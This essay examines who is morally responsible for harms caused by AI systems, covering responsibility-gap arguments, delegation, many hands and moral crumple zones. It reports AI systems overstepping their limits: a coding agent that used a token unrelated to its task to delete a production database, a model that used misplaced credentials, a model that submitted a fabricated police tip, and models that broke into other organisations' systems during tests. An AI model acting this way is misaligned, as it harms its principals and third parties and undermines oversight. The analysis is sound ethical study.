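# Moral Responsibility for the Actions of AI: Present Systems and a Hypothetical Independent AI

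## What responsibility and agency mean, and the two kinds of AI compared

The question of who deserves blame or praise for what artificial intelligence (AI) systems do belongs to ethics and has close ties to law. The modern debate began in 2004, when the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn from experience can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. He called this a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Other philosophers reply that the people who build, sell and use such machines remain responsible, and a few hold that an AI system could itself bear part of the blame.

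Nearly all of this debate concerns systems that people own and direct. An AI with a will of its own and nobody in charge of it is so far only a thought experiment, but it tests the same ideas, because in both cases who is responsible depends on what responsibility requires.

### Causing harm, deserving blame and having to pay

The word "responsible" covers several relations between a person and an event. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, separate them with the example of a scientist who carries a glass tube of toxic material. A fly gets into her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but we would not normally condemn her. If she instead drops the tube because she wants her colleagues dead, she is also morally responsible, which means that she is a fitting target of disapproval or punishment, even if nobody punishes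 her.

Lauwaert and Oimann add role responsibility, the duties that come with a position. The scientist's job may require her to check her tubes for cracks, and if she skips the check, she can deserve blame for an accident she didn't intend. Role responsibility matters for AI because the firms involved rarely intend the harm.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or bear a penalty, and it can exist without moral blame. A delivery company usually has to pay when its driver carelessly dents a parked car, even if the managers chose and trained the driver well. A person can also deserve blame without being liable, for example by promising to sit with a sick friend and then staying home to watch television.

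### What moral responsibility requires

Moral responsibility has more than one sense. Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability in *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996), and David Shoemaker argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that answerability is distinct from both.

An act is attributable to a person when it expresses their values, cares or character. A man who enjoys a rival's bad luck shows something mean in himself, even if he tells no one and does no harm. A person is answerable for an act when others can sensibly ask for their reasons. A coach can ask a chess player why she gave up her bishop, because she saw some reason for the move, but can't sensibly ask her to justify a hiccup. A person is accountable for an act when it is also appropriate for others to resent them, demand an apology or impose a sanction. A friend who spreads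 a secret is accountable to the person who confided it.

A young child can be responsible in one of these senses but not another. A four-year-old who hits his brother can often explain why, and his parents will ask him to, but they do not think he deserves the blame an adult would. Present AI systems also readily give reasons when asked, but this alone does not show that the reasons guided the act, that the act reflects a character, or that the system could deserve a sanction.

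Most accounts of accountability set two conditions, which go back to Aristotle's discussion of force and ignorance in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The control condition requires that the person had enough control over what happened. A driver who crashes through a fence during a first-ever seizure does not meet it. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what the act involved. A host who unknowingly serves nuts from a falsely labelled packet has an excuse, but not if the label was accurate and he never looked at it, because he should have known.

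A person can seem blameworthy for a harm even if they lacked control or knowledge when it happened. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to steer by the time of the crash. Philosophers explain the blame by "tracing" responsibility for the crash back to the earlier decision to drink before driving, which the driver made with control and knowledge. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas objected that the earlier decision often fails the knowledge condition too. He imagined a man who made himself callous as a teenager to be popular, and who years later dismisses employees with needless cruelty. The teenager could hardly have foreseen the dismissals.

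The same difficulty arises when an AI agent runs a harmful command that nobody ordered. Tracing responsibility leads back to the people who trained, configured or deployed the agent, and what they deserve depends on what they could have foreseen at the time.

Control also raises the problem of free will. Compatibilists hold that free will and responsibility can exist even if earlier causes determine every event. Libertarians about free will (unrelated to political libertarians) hold that people have free will, and that they could not have it if earlier causes determined every choice. Sceptics deny that anyone has the kind of free will that would make people deserve blame. In *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), David Bourget and David Chalmers reported that about 59 per cent of respondents to their 2020 PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19 per cent libertarianism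 and 11 per cent the view that there is no free will. The survey measures philosophers' opinions and doesn't show which view is correct, but most of those who answered cannot rule out a machine's responsibility merely because its workings have causes. Many compatibilists instead ask whether an agent is reasons-responsive, meaning that it can recognise reasons and act differently when the reasons differ.

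A moral agent is a being that can recognise moral reasons and act on them, so that others can hold it to moral demands. Philosophers call a being that can be wronged a moral patient. Newborn babies and dogs are moral patients but not moral agents. As Lauwaert and Oimann point out, we do not hold a dog responsible when its tail knocks over a vase. Showing that people could wrong an AI system would therefore not show that it deserves blame for what it does.

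### Present AI systems and independent AI

Engineers use the word "agent" in a much weaker sense than moral philosophers do. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency along seven dimensions: representing the environment, pursuing goals, forming expectations about the value of different actions, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all of this independently. Each comes in degrees. A sponge larva swimming towards light has a little agency on this scale, and so does a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room. A product can therefore be an AI agent in this sense without being blameworthy for what it does.

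A present AI agent is built around a trained model, usually a large language model. The model is a network of numerical settings that its developer adjusts, first so that it predicts text well and then so that its outputs score well with human or automatic graders. The model alone only produces output. A surrounding program turns it into an agent by sending it standing instructions, a task and a description of the available tools, such as a web browser or a command line. When the model's output contains a command, the program runs it and sends back the result, and the model produces the next step. This repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or someone stops it. What the agent can do depends on the tools and passwords it can access, which may be more than anyone meant to give it.

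The agent acts on behalf of a principal, which is a person or organisation. Often several parties influence what the agent does. The developer shapes the model's general behaviour, a second firm writes the standing instructions for its product, and a customer supplies the task.

The customer does not spell out every step, and the usefulness of agents depends on that. A passenger gives a driverless taxi a destination and leaves the route to the car. Chai and Railton observe that people still mostly set the end goals of AI systems, whose freedom lies in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans. Humans and other natural agents can also change their end goals. An independent AI would share that power, and it would differ from a present system in other ways too:

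| | Present AI system | Independent AI |
|---|---|---|
| End goals | Mostly come from people | Its own |
| Power to revise them | Developers retrain the model; users change the task | The AI changes them in the light of its own reasons |
| Persistence | Often separate sessions, sometimes with stored memory | One continuing agent that remembers its acts and plans for its own future |
| Principal | A developer, product maker, customer or several of these | None |

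Of these features, the lack of a principal is the easiest to produce and the least informative about the AI's mind. Someone could start an ordinary agent on a rented server, pay in advance and vanish. The agent would then be ownerless, with nobody others could identify and hold to account, but it would still be pursuing its original task. An independent AI is a hypothetical system that also has a human-like will. Present systems may be closer to it in some respects than in others, so an improvement in one respect, such as better memory, would not by itself make an agent independent.

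### The PocketOS deletion

One incident illustrates most of the difficulties that present systems raise. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live records, on 24 April 2026. The most detailed account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. He wrote it as an injured party the next day, when the data still seemed lost and he had already contacted lawyers.

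The agent was Cursor, running on the model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing, when it found a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an API token, which works like a password between programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single delete command to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data. Nine seconds later the production database was gone, and the backups on the same volume appeared to be gone too. On Saturday morning people came to collect rental cars and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

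Before the incident, the model's developer, Anthropic, had published a system card, a long report on the model's testing, which described similar behaviour when its own staff used the model. Given a task on the code-sharing site GitHub but no login, Opus 4.6 found and used a misplaced access token, aware that it belonged to another user. Another time, it shut down all of a user's processes because it took one of them to be broken. The test results were mixed. Across more than a hundred coding scenarios, the model was more cautious than its predecessor about destructive steps such as deleting data volumes. But when it operated software through a graphical interface, it often worked around obstacles without approval, even when told not to.

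Anthropic therefore knew, and had said publicly, that the model sometimes used credentials without permission. This is good evidence on the knowledge condition, both for Anthropic and for any business customer that could have read the card. It is weaker evidence that anyone should have expected the loss of a whole production database, because the model had improved at avoiding destructive commands.

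Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, supplied the agent product, which included the standing instructions and the program that ran the model's commands. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop commands from altering or destroying production systems, but no guardrail stopped this command. When Tom's Hardware covered the recovery a few days later in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), the site had seen no statement about the incident from Cursor or Anthropic.

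PocketOS, the customer, gave the agent the task, chose what Crane calls the flagship model and added its own safety rules. It had also created the token, to add and remove web domains, and stored it where the agent could find it. Crane says that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete data, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known. If that is right, PocketOS lacked the relevant knowledge, but it is still open to question whether a firm in its position should have checked.

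Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He accepts that Railway's interface for programs carried out the deletion immediately and offered no way to undo it, while its dashboard for human users already delayed the same action by 48 hours. He disputes Crane's claim that every token had full powers, writing that some could be limited to one workspace or project, although the process for creating a token did not make this choice obvious. Both men may be partly right. Except for a login system for outside apps, the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict which part of an account a token can reach, but don't restrict it to one kind of operation, such as changing domains.

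They also disagreed about the backups. Crane believed that the deletion had destroyed them, whereas Abdelwahab says that they only looked unavailable and that Railway keeps further copies offsite. A usable copy did survive, which supports Abdelwahab on that point. By 27 April Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Some later coverage, including *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), describes a restoration from a three-month-old backup, but PocketOS used that backup as a stopgap before the recovery. The harm to be judged is therefore several days of disruption for PocketOS and its customers, not a permanent loss. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs.

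After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed the command would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken the rules it was given. Crane calls this a confession, but it deserves less weight than one, because a language model can compose a plausible explanation from the conversation record whether or not it matches what produced the earlier command. The reply also quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code. The deletion was not a git command, although the rule's purpose plainly covers it. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about much else but agree that no person ordered the deletion, which is better evidence for that than the agent's reply.

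Neither company described the agent's part consistently. Crane wrote that it had acted entirely on its own initiative, yet he blamed the incident on failures by Cursor and Railway and on the backup design, and put off the question of the model's responsibility. Railway's Sarah Bedell told Chandler that a "rogue customer AI" had received a token with full permissions, which implies that the agent was PocketOS's responsibility. Abdelwahab wrote that the agent had decided deletion was a reasonable step, then that a next-word predictor will do what next-word predictors do.

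## The view that people alone are responsible for what present AI does

PocketOS and Railway both spoke at times as if the agent were to blame for the deletion, but each expected a company to answer for it. Most people would probably do the same. The philosopher Zoë Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, calls this the Standard View, which holds that humans bear all the moral responsibility when a machine causes harm.

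The view consists of two claims. The first is that a present AI system cannot be responsible for what it does, and the second is that some person or organisation is responsible for it. Matthias accepted the first claim and rejected the second, so each needs its own argument.

To support the first claim, Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, borrows three conditions from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. A responsible agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options morally, and have enough control to choose between them. Dai allows that a language model might represent complex moral judgements, but points out that ranking one action above another is different from being able to take it. That objection is somewhat weaker now that agents can run commands, since nothing outside the PocketOS agent forced it to delete the volume. Dai's other argument, which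 does not depend on what AI can do, concerns a rival conception of agency, in which an agent decides according to its own desires. Dai thinks AI systems are better understood as the outcome of a political process in which people with conflicting aims settle how a system should behave.

*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) traces much of the confusion over who is responsible to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without step-by-step direction, while Kant used it for a being that gives itself moral law, which no current AI system does. A company that explains a deleted database as "autonomous behaviour" draws attention away from the people who set the permissions, designed the training and authorised the deployment.

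### Human choices behind the machine

In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Deborah Johnson (2014) replied to Matthias and Sparrow that the idea of a responsibility gap treats two separate decisions as one. People might decide to use a machine that they neither understand nor control, but they would still have to decide whether anyone should answer for what it does. For example, a town that allows driverless buses on its streets can insist that the manufacturer explain every crash, even if the buses' software is opaque.

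Johnson focuses mainly on accountability, as defined by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. An actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a customer or the public, which can ask questions, pass judgement and sometimes impose consequences. These relationships rest on expectations that people create. Engineers, for instance, encouraged the public to expect answers from them by publishing codes of professional conduct. Johnson accepts that a future society might hold nobody accountable for its robots. But people would have chosen that arrangement, and she sees good reason to choose otherwise, because holding people responsible keeps pressure on developers to make their machines safe.

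Her argument shows that people can always arrange for someone to answer for a machine, but not that this person deserves blame. A town could make its mayor answer for every lightning strike, but the mayor wouldn't deserve blame for them. Johnson cites writers who reject the control condition because the law sometimes makes people pay for what they could not control, but this shows only that people can be liable for such things, not that they are to blame.

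In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), a title she meant as a claim about tools and not as a defence of slavery, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that robots are entirely our responsibility because people design, make, own and operate them. People also determine a robot's goals, either directly or by choosing how it acquires its intelligence. The indirect route matters for present AI. For example, nobody wrote code telling Opus 4.6 to use a stray token, but Anthropic chose the training that produced a model that would. Bryson added in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018) that AI's place in society is for people to decide, and that even if they could build a machine that was a moral agent, they would do better not to. She makes a strong case about who shaped the machine but says less about what those people could have foreseen.

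Porter tries to bridge that distance with the idea of delegation. One of her examples is a care home whose manager, David, brings in robots to help residents stand up. Engineers developed the robots with physical therapists and specialists in old age, and the robots adapt to each person. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot pull too hard, which causes Tom severe pain. Arguably nobody was careless in failing to foresee this.

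Porter holds that the harm is still attributable to everyone who took part in the decision to delegate the task. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she means that the harm gives others a basis for appraising these people morally. They include David, who delegated the task on the spot, and those who had earlier designed the robot, set its limits and approved it for the purpose. The harm is attributable to them even though they lacked control and foresight at the moment of the injury, because they chose to hand the task over.

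The principals deserve blame only if they were negligent, if they weighed the size and likelihood of the risk but left out moral values, or if their purpose did not justify exposing residents to the risk. Helping residents stand and sparing staff heavy lifting looks like a good purpose, so David and the engineers may owe Tom an explanation without deserving blame. Porter means this framework to cover future systems as well, but she does not think people must always bear the responsibility alone. Machines could conceivably learn to act for the sake of others, and might then share a little of the responsibility.

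Vargas's objection to tracing seems to apply here, since the principals could not have foreseen Tom's injury when they chose the robot. Porter answers by treating delegation as an exception to the usual conditions of control and knowledge, but a critic can fairly ask why delegating a task should justify an exception. Her account of blame is less vulnerable to Vargas's objection, because it depends on an assessment of risks and purposes that the principals could have made at the time.

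In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm looked instead at what people keep doing after they delegate a task. He accepted that self-driving cars and military robots have a fairly sophisticated kind of agency, but argued that they act in collaborations that people initiate, supervise and manage, not on their own. He compared this to an adult and a child who rob a bank together on the adult's initiative. Even if the child does most of the work, we hold the adult responsible. Similarly, a carmaker that monitors its cars and updates their software is managing them even when nobody is at the wheel. Nyholm's description fits an AI agent less well the longer it runs unwatched, because supervision is then reduced to the limits that people set in advance.

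### Assigning responsibility for the PocketOS deletion

Someone who wants to apply these accounts to a particular harm can ask six questions:

1. Who set the system going, by building it, supplying it or giving it the task?
2. Who could have prevented the harm, including people who delegated nothing to the system?
3. Who knew of the danger, or should have known?
4. If nobody had control and knowledge when the harm happened, to which earlier decisions does it trace?
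5. Did the purpose of those decisions justify the risk, given the precautions available?
6. How does blame divide among the parties that remain?

Anthropic trained the model behind the PocketOS agent, Anysphere built it into Cursor, and PocketOS gave it the task. Railway hosted the data and its interface carried out the deletion, but an account based purely on delegation would leave Railway out because it did not set the agent going. Including Railway also requires Johnson's broader idea that every contributor answers for its own part.

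Nobody could realistically have stepped in during the nine seconds the deletion took. It had to be prevented beforehand, and all four companies could have helped. PocketOS could have stored the token where the agent would not find it, and it could have kept a newer backup with another provider instead of relying on one that was three months old. Anysphere could have made Cursor wait for a person's approval before running any command that deletes data. Railway could have offered tokens limited to one kind of operation, or delayed deletions by programs as it already did for deletions from its dashboard. Anthropic could have trained the model further before releasing it.

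Railway had the most specific knowledge of the danger. It knew how its own interface worked, and the 48-hour delay on the dashboard suggests it had already thought about people deleting things by mistake. Anthropic knew that the model sometimes used credentials without permission, but not that this customer had left a powerful one where the model could find it. Anysphere should have known which commands its guardrails would stop, since it advertised them as protection for production systems. PocketOS saw some risk, since it added safety rules of its own, but by Crane's account it did not know what the token could do. A firm that holds other businesses' live records should check what any credential it stores can do, whether or not it uses an AI agent, though the lack of a warning from Railway makes the lapse easier to excuse.

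The deletion therefore traces back to several earlier decisions: to store the token in an ordinary file, to let programs delete volumes immediately, to ship guardrails with a gap in them, and to release a model with a known behavioral flaw. Vargas's objection has little force against these decisions, because backups, delays and guardrails are meant to protect data from unwanted commands.

It was reasonable to use a coding agent for routine work, and saving a programmer's time could justify a small risk. But much of the risk fell on car-rental businesses that had no say, and the missing precautions would have taken little effort, so the fault lay in delegating without them. The delay on Railway's dashboard is better evidence that Railway was at fault than its later decision to extend the delay, because the dashboard delay predates the deletion. The later change doesn't prove fault, since people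 often improve things after an accident they could not have expected. Anthropic has the best defence, because its model was useful to many customers and more careful about destructive commands than its predecessor, and the company had published the model's failings.

One company can deserve more blame without another deserving less. The companies also answer to different people. Railway answers to PocketOS for instant deletion and for tokens whose powers were easy to misunderstand. PocketOS was a victim in that relationship, but it answers to the rental businesses for where it kept the token and for relying on a single provider for recent backups. Anysphere answers for guardrails that didn't work as customers could expect. Anthropic answers for releasing the model with a known tendency and for how clearly it warned customers about that tendency. On the facts Crane and Abdelwahab give, Railway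 and PocketOS seem to deserve the most blame and Anthropic the least. How much Anysphere deserves depends on why the guardrails failed.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Fewer parties could be responsible when the same company develops and operates the system. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several such cases. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip on 18 July 2026 about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's job was to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and perform them. One page described a killing and contained a form for tips.

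The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the scene, although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, adds that the instructions forbade the model to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms.

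Anthropic trained the model, wrote these instructions and chose to run the test on live websites, so no other company shares responsibility for starting it. Anthropic could have prevented the tip by testing on copies of websites or blocking outgoing forms. Its list of forbidden actions shows that it had foreseen that the model might do something harmful on a real site, and a random selection of webpages will include forms that real people read. Someone might reply that the model broke its instructions, because a false witness statement is destructive. Even if it did, responsibility leads back to Anthropic, which trained the model to follow instructions.

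Testing models on realistic tasks has a legitimate purpose. But Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works, which suggests that the access was not essential. The tip did little harm because it ended up as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic therefore has less harm to answer for, but this outcome owed more to luck than to planning and does not make the test any more careful.

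Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Haiku 4.5 had no part in that delay, so even someone who thinks the model shares responsibility for the tip must hold people entirely responsible for the delay.

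Anthropic also learned more during those weeks. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, so from then on it had a strong reason to look for further cases. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts (records of what its models did) and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged in the first pass. The search found no other case as serious as the break-ins. It may not have covered the Philadelphia test, or it may have passed over the tip as less serious.

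Nobody could read all the transcripts, which partly excuses Anthropic. But Anthropic decided how many tests to run, and a list of every form its models had submitted on live websites would have been much shorter than the transcripts. After 28 September it could no longer claim that it didn't know. Nine days is not long for checking the facts and looking for similar cases, but Anthropic could have called the police before it finished.

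### The problem of many hands

Even inside one company, several people may have chosen the webpages, written the instructions and decided what to monitor, and perhaps none of them did anything that deserves much blame on its own. Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. Sometimes outsiders just can't find out who did what, which better records would solve. The problem is harder when everyone knows the facts and each contribution still looks trivial.

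Suppose a developer releases a model that misreads the date in one of every ten thousand bookings, and a travel company using it removes a confirmation screen because customers find it tedious. The model books one customer for the wrong day. She skims the email with her tickets, misses the error, and arrives a day late for a funeral. Medsker and Virmani describe such failures as "everyone's and no one's".

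Workflows that link several AI agents involve more people in each outcome. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a conceptual paper in *Digital Society* calls the gradual loss of moral responsibility from one step to the next a "responsibility cascade". For example, one model might draft a plan and another retrieve the data before a tool carries out a transaction, and whoever set up each step can blame those who set up the others. This is one way responsibility could be lost, but it would take studies of real workflows to find out how often it happens.

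Defenders of human responsibility can answer many of these cases. Each contributor's duties depend partly on what the others are likely to do. If a travel company knows that models misread dates and customers skim emails, it has a strong reason to keep its confirmation screen, so removing it is a worse lapse than it first appears. Firms can also give someone the job of checking that the steps are safe together. That person has a role responsibility that an engineer working on a single step lacks. If the firm gave nobody the job, its directors answer for the omission.

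In *Group Agency* (2011), from which Dai takes the three conditions, List and Pettit go further and argue that an organised group can itself be a responsible agent. If they are right, Anthropic can deserve blame for the false tip even if none of its employees deserves much. Their argument helps less when the people involved work for separate firms with no common management, as in the PocketOS case. An investigator can still do what Johnson describes for other accidents and ask whether each firm's design was adequate, whether its instructions explained enough and whether the users followed them. In some cases the answer to all of these questions will be yes, even though harm occurred.

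### The moral crumple zone

Organisations often deal with the problem of many hands by naming one responsible person in advance. A September 2026 article from MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, drawing on a panel of 29 experts, recommended naming a human accountable for every decision and governing the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it. SmarterArticles points out that naming someone is much easier than governing the whole system, and that the person named may be an employee who did not design the agent, cannot fully inspect it and had little power to stop it.

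The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator nearest to an automated system can end up absorbing the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She compared this to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was shut because a light on the control panel had gone out. The light went out when the system sent the valve the signal to close, whether or not it had closed. Much of the blame fell on the operators.

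Something similar can happen in a bank. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States who regularly used AI or other decision software: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. They spent about an hour and a half with each worker at the workplace, including a demonstration of the system. The doctors still made the final decisions. In finance, software approved or refused loans and the staff had to explain the result to customers, which made them what the study calls "explainers-of-record". One banker said that customers never ask the system why it turned them down: "they're asking me."

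A loan officer saw two friends in very similar situations get opposite decisions, and could only tell them he didn't know why. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. They thought the software had missed these circumstances, but they had few ways to correct this. In the management group, departing from the system's recommendation had to be justified, while following it needed little explanation, which gives workers a reason to follow recommendations they doubt.

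Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for the general pattern in which workers remain accountable for outcomes they no longer decide. The sample is small, and each pattern came mainly from one industry, so the bankers' position may result as much from banking as from AI. They did not interview customers or the managers who had chosen the systems for their organisations. The interviews also show workers having to explain decisions, which is less than being blamed for a disaster. Other evidence supports their finding, however. SmarterArticles reports a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology in which workers also had to defend AI decisions they had not made, and participants in the experiments of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) blamed a human more than an AI for the same action.

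This is a serious objection to always naming somebody, but a weaker one to the view that people are responsible, because calling a worker a scapegoat implies that the blame belongs elsewhere. The loan officer could neither see the software's reasons nor change its decision, so he meets neither the knowledge condition nor the control condition. The same six questions point instead to the managers who introduced the software and gave him no way to correct it.

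Lee and colleagues suggest that, before introducing a system, organisations should decide where in the decision process it will be used, who will answer for its output and what that person will need. A bank could show the loan officer the main reasons for each refusal and let him send doubtful cases back for review. If he then passed on a refusal he could see was mistaken, he would deserve some of the blame.

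Tom's injury is harder for the view to deal with. It would be easy but unfair to blame a carer standing next to the robot. But if David, the engineers and the people who approved the robot all took proper care for a good purpose, then on Porter's account they are not to blame either. Some people would owe Tom an explanation, and perhaps help, but he could not fairly resent any of them.

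## The view that some AI harms leave no one responsible

Tom's injury resembles the cases that led Matthias to deny that someone is always responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias imagined an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that could change the way it walks. It learns by experimenting that galloping saves its battery, and it injures a small child while galloping through a flat. The manufacturer never programmed the gallop and the parents only switched on a toy, so perhaps nobody deserves blame.

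### Matthias's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some machines that learn cause harm through behaviour that neither their makers nor their operators could predict or control.
2. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
3. Nobody and nothing else is responsible in their place.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for these harms.

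Matthias did not state the third premise, but the conclusion needs it, because a group of people or the machine itself might otherwise be responsible.

Matthias supported the second premise with examples of ordinary machines. A manufacturer's instructions tell the operator how a device will behave, and by using it as instructed the operator accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Sometimes neither the operator nor the manufacturer has control, and in those cases we already blame nobody. His example is a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, the technician isn't at fault.

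The first premise rests on how programming has changed. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect the program and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can simply read, so its maker has to test it to find out what it will do. If the machine keeps learning while it works, the tests go out of date. Matthias described an office lift system that learns by trial and error to adjust to changes in traffic, such as when a week-long conference fills the 34th floor. Learning this way means it will make some errors. If it strands an executive for half an hour and he misses an important meeting, the manufacturer could not have predicted that particular failure, and could not have removed all such failures without removing the learning.

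Matthias considered two objections in his footnotes. He accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but thought this was different from being responsible for the failure. He also accepted that a manufacturer could predict how often its lifts go wrong, but argued that a statistic does not rule out error and so does not settle who is responsible. Both objections matter more now that developers publish warnings and statistics about their models.

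He thought the gap would widen because society could not realistically give up learning machines. He also treated moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look larger than it is, since someone can be legally liable without being to blame.

### Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft directed by an AI that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The AI understood the situation and had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and nothing malfunctioned. The same act by a human pilot would be a war crime, and Sparrow asked who should stand trial when an AI commits it.

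Sparrow began with the programmers, who would be responsible if they had been negligent. But they may have told the military that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compared blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

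The commanding officer seems a better candidate. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow accepted this reasoning for existing weapons. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence but don't determine what it does, and he thought that at some point it would become unfair to blame the officer for the machine's choice. He also ruled out holding the machine responsible, because punishment requires a capacity to suffer, which he doubted machines would ever have.

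Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons at all. A just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, because enemies and their families are owed at least that much respect. Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while. But he expected armies to drop the requirement as combat became too fast for human decisions and enemies learned to jam the radio links.

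The two arguments are often cited together, but they rest on different conditions. Matthias's argument requires only that nobody could predict or control the machine. Sparrow held that an officer is still responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, and that the difficulty begins when the machine acts on its own ends. His argument is therefore harder to apply to present AI systems, because people still set most of their end goals. The PocketOS agent, for example, chose to delete a volume while doing a task PocketOS had given it.

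Sparrow compared future autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to deserve the blame. Lauwaert and Oimann object that if an officer arms a child who then kills civilians, most people would hold the officer responsible. That seems right, but arming a child is wrong whatever the child does. A commander who had good reason to use an autonomous weapon and took every reasonable precaution would be much harder to blame.

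### The retribution gap and three others

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argued that when a person suffers a serious wrong, others usually look for a culprit to punish, but if a robot did the harm, they may find nobody who deserves punishment. According to Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, this worried Danaher because the public relies on the law to manage its desire for retribution and may stop trusting it if the law fails to do so. Danaher also warned that people might turn on a scapegoat.

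People quickly find someone to blame. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), reported that while Crane was blaming his suppliers for the PocketOS deletion, people online were blaming Crane. They did so within four days, when much about the deletion was still in dispute. This suggests that a retribution gap would lead to hasty blame more often than to no blame.

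Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the responsibility gap is four gaps. The first is the one Matthias described, a culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain to one another what they did and why, as when David cannot tell Tom why the robot pulled so hard. In a public accountability gap, officials cannot explain a decision to citizens, as when a benefits office does not know why its software stopped someone's payments. An active responsibility gap exists before any harm occurs, when the people who build or use a system do not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or cannot do it.

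The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better records could help the benefits office explain its decision, and training could teach an engineer what her job includes, but neither would give the injured child's parents someone who deserved their anger.

### Replies to the argument

Daniel Tigard rejected the conclusion outright in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argued that responsibility is a flexible practice with several forms, and that people can extend it to new kinds of technology. For example, someone can owe an explanation without having had the control that would justify resentment. This denies the second premise for the milder forms of responsibility. Tigard also allowed that people might direct some of their responses at the machine, which challenges the third premise. His reply works well against the idea that nobody is responsible in any sense,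 but it does less to close the culpability gap, because the parents could get a full explanation from AIBO's manufacturer and still have nobody to resent.

In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) also denies the third premise, but assigns responsibility to people in groups. In his view, either many individuals share the responsibility, which is the old problem of many hands, or a collective agent such as a company bears it. This fits the PocketOS deletion well, since four companies contributed to it. It fits the robot dog case less well, because if everyone involved took proper care, both individually and as a company, there is no blame to divide.

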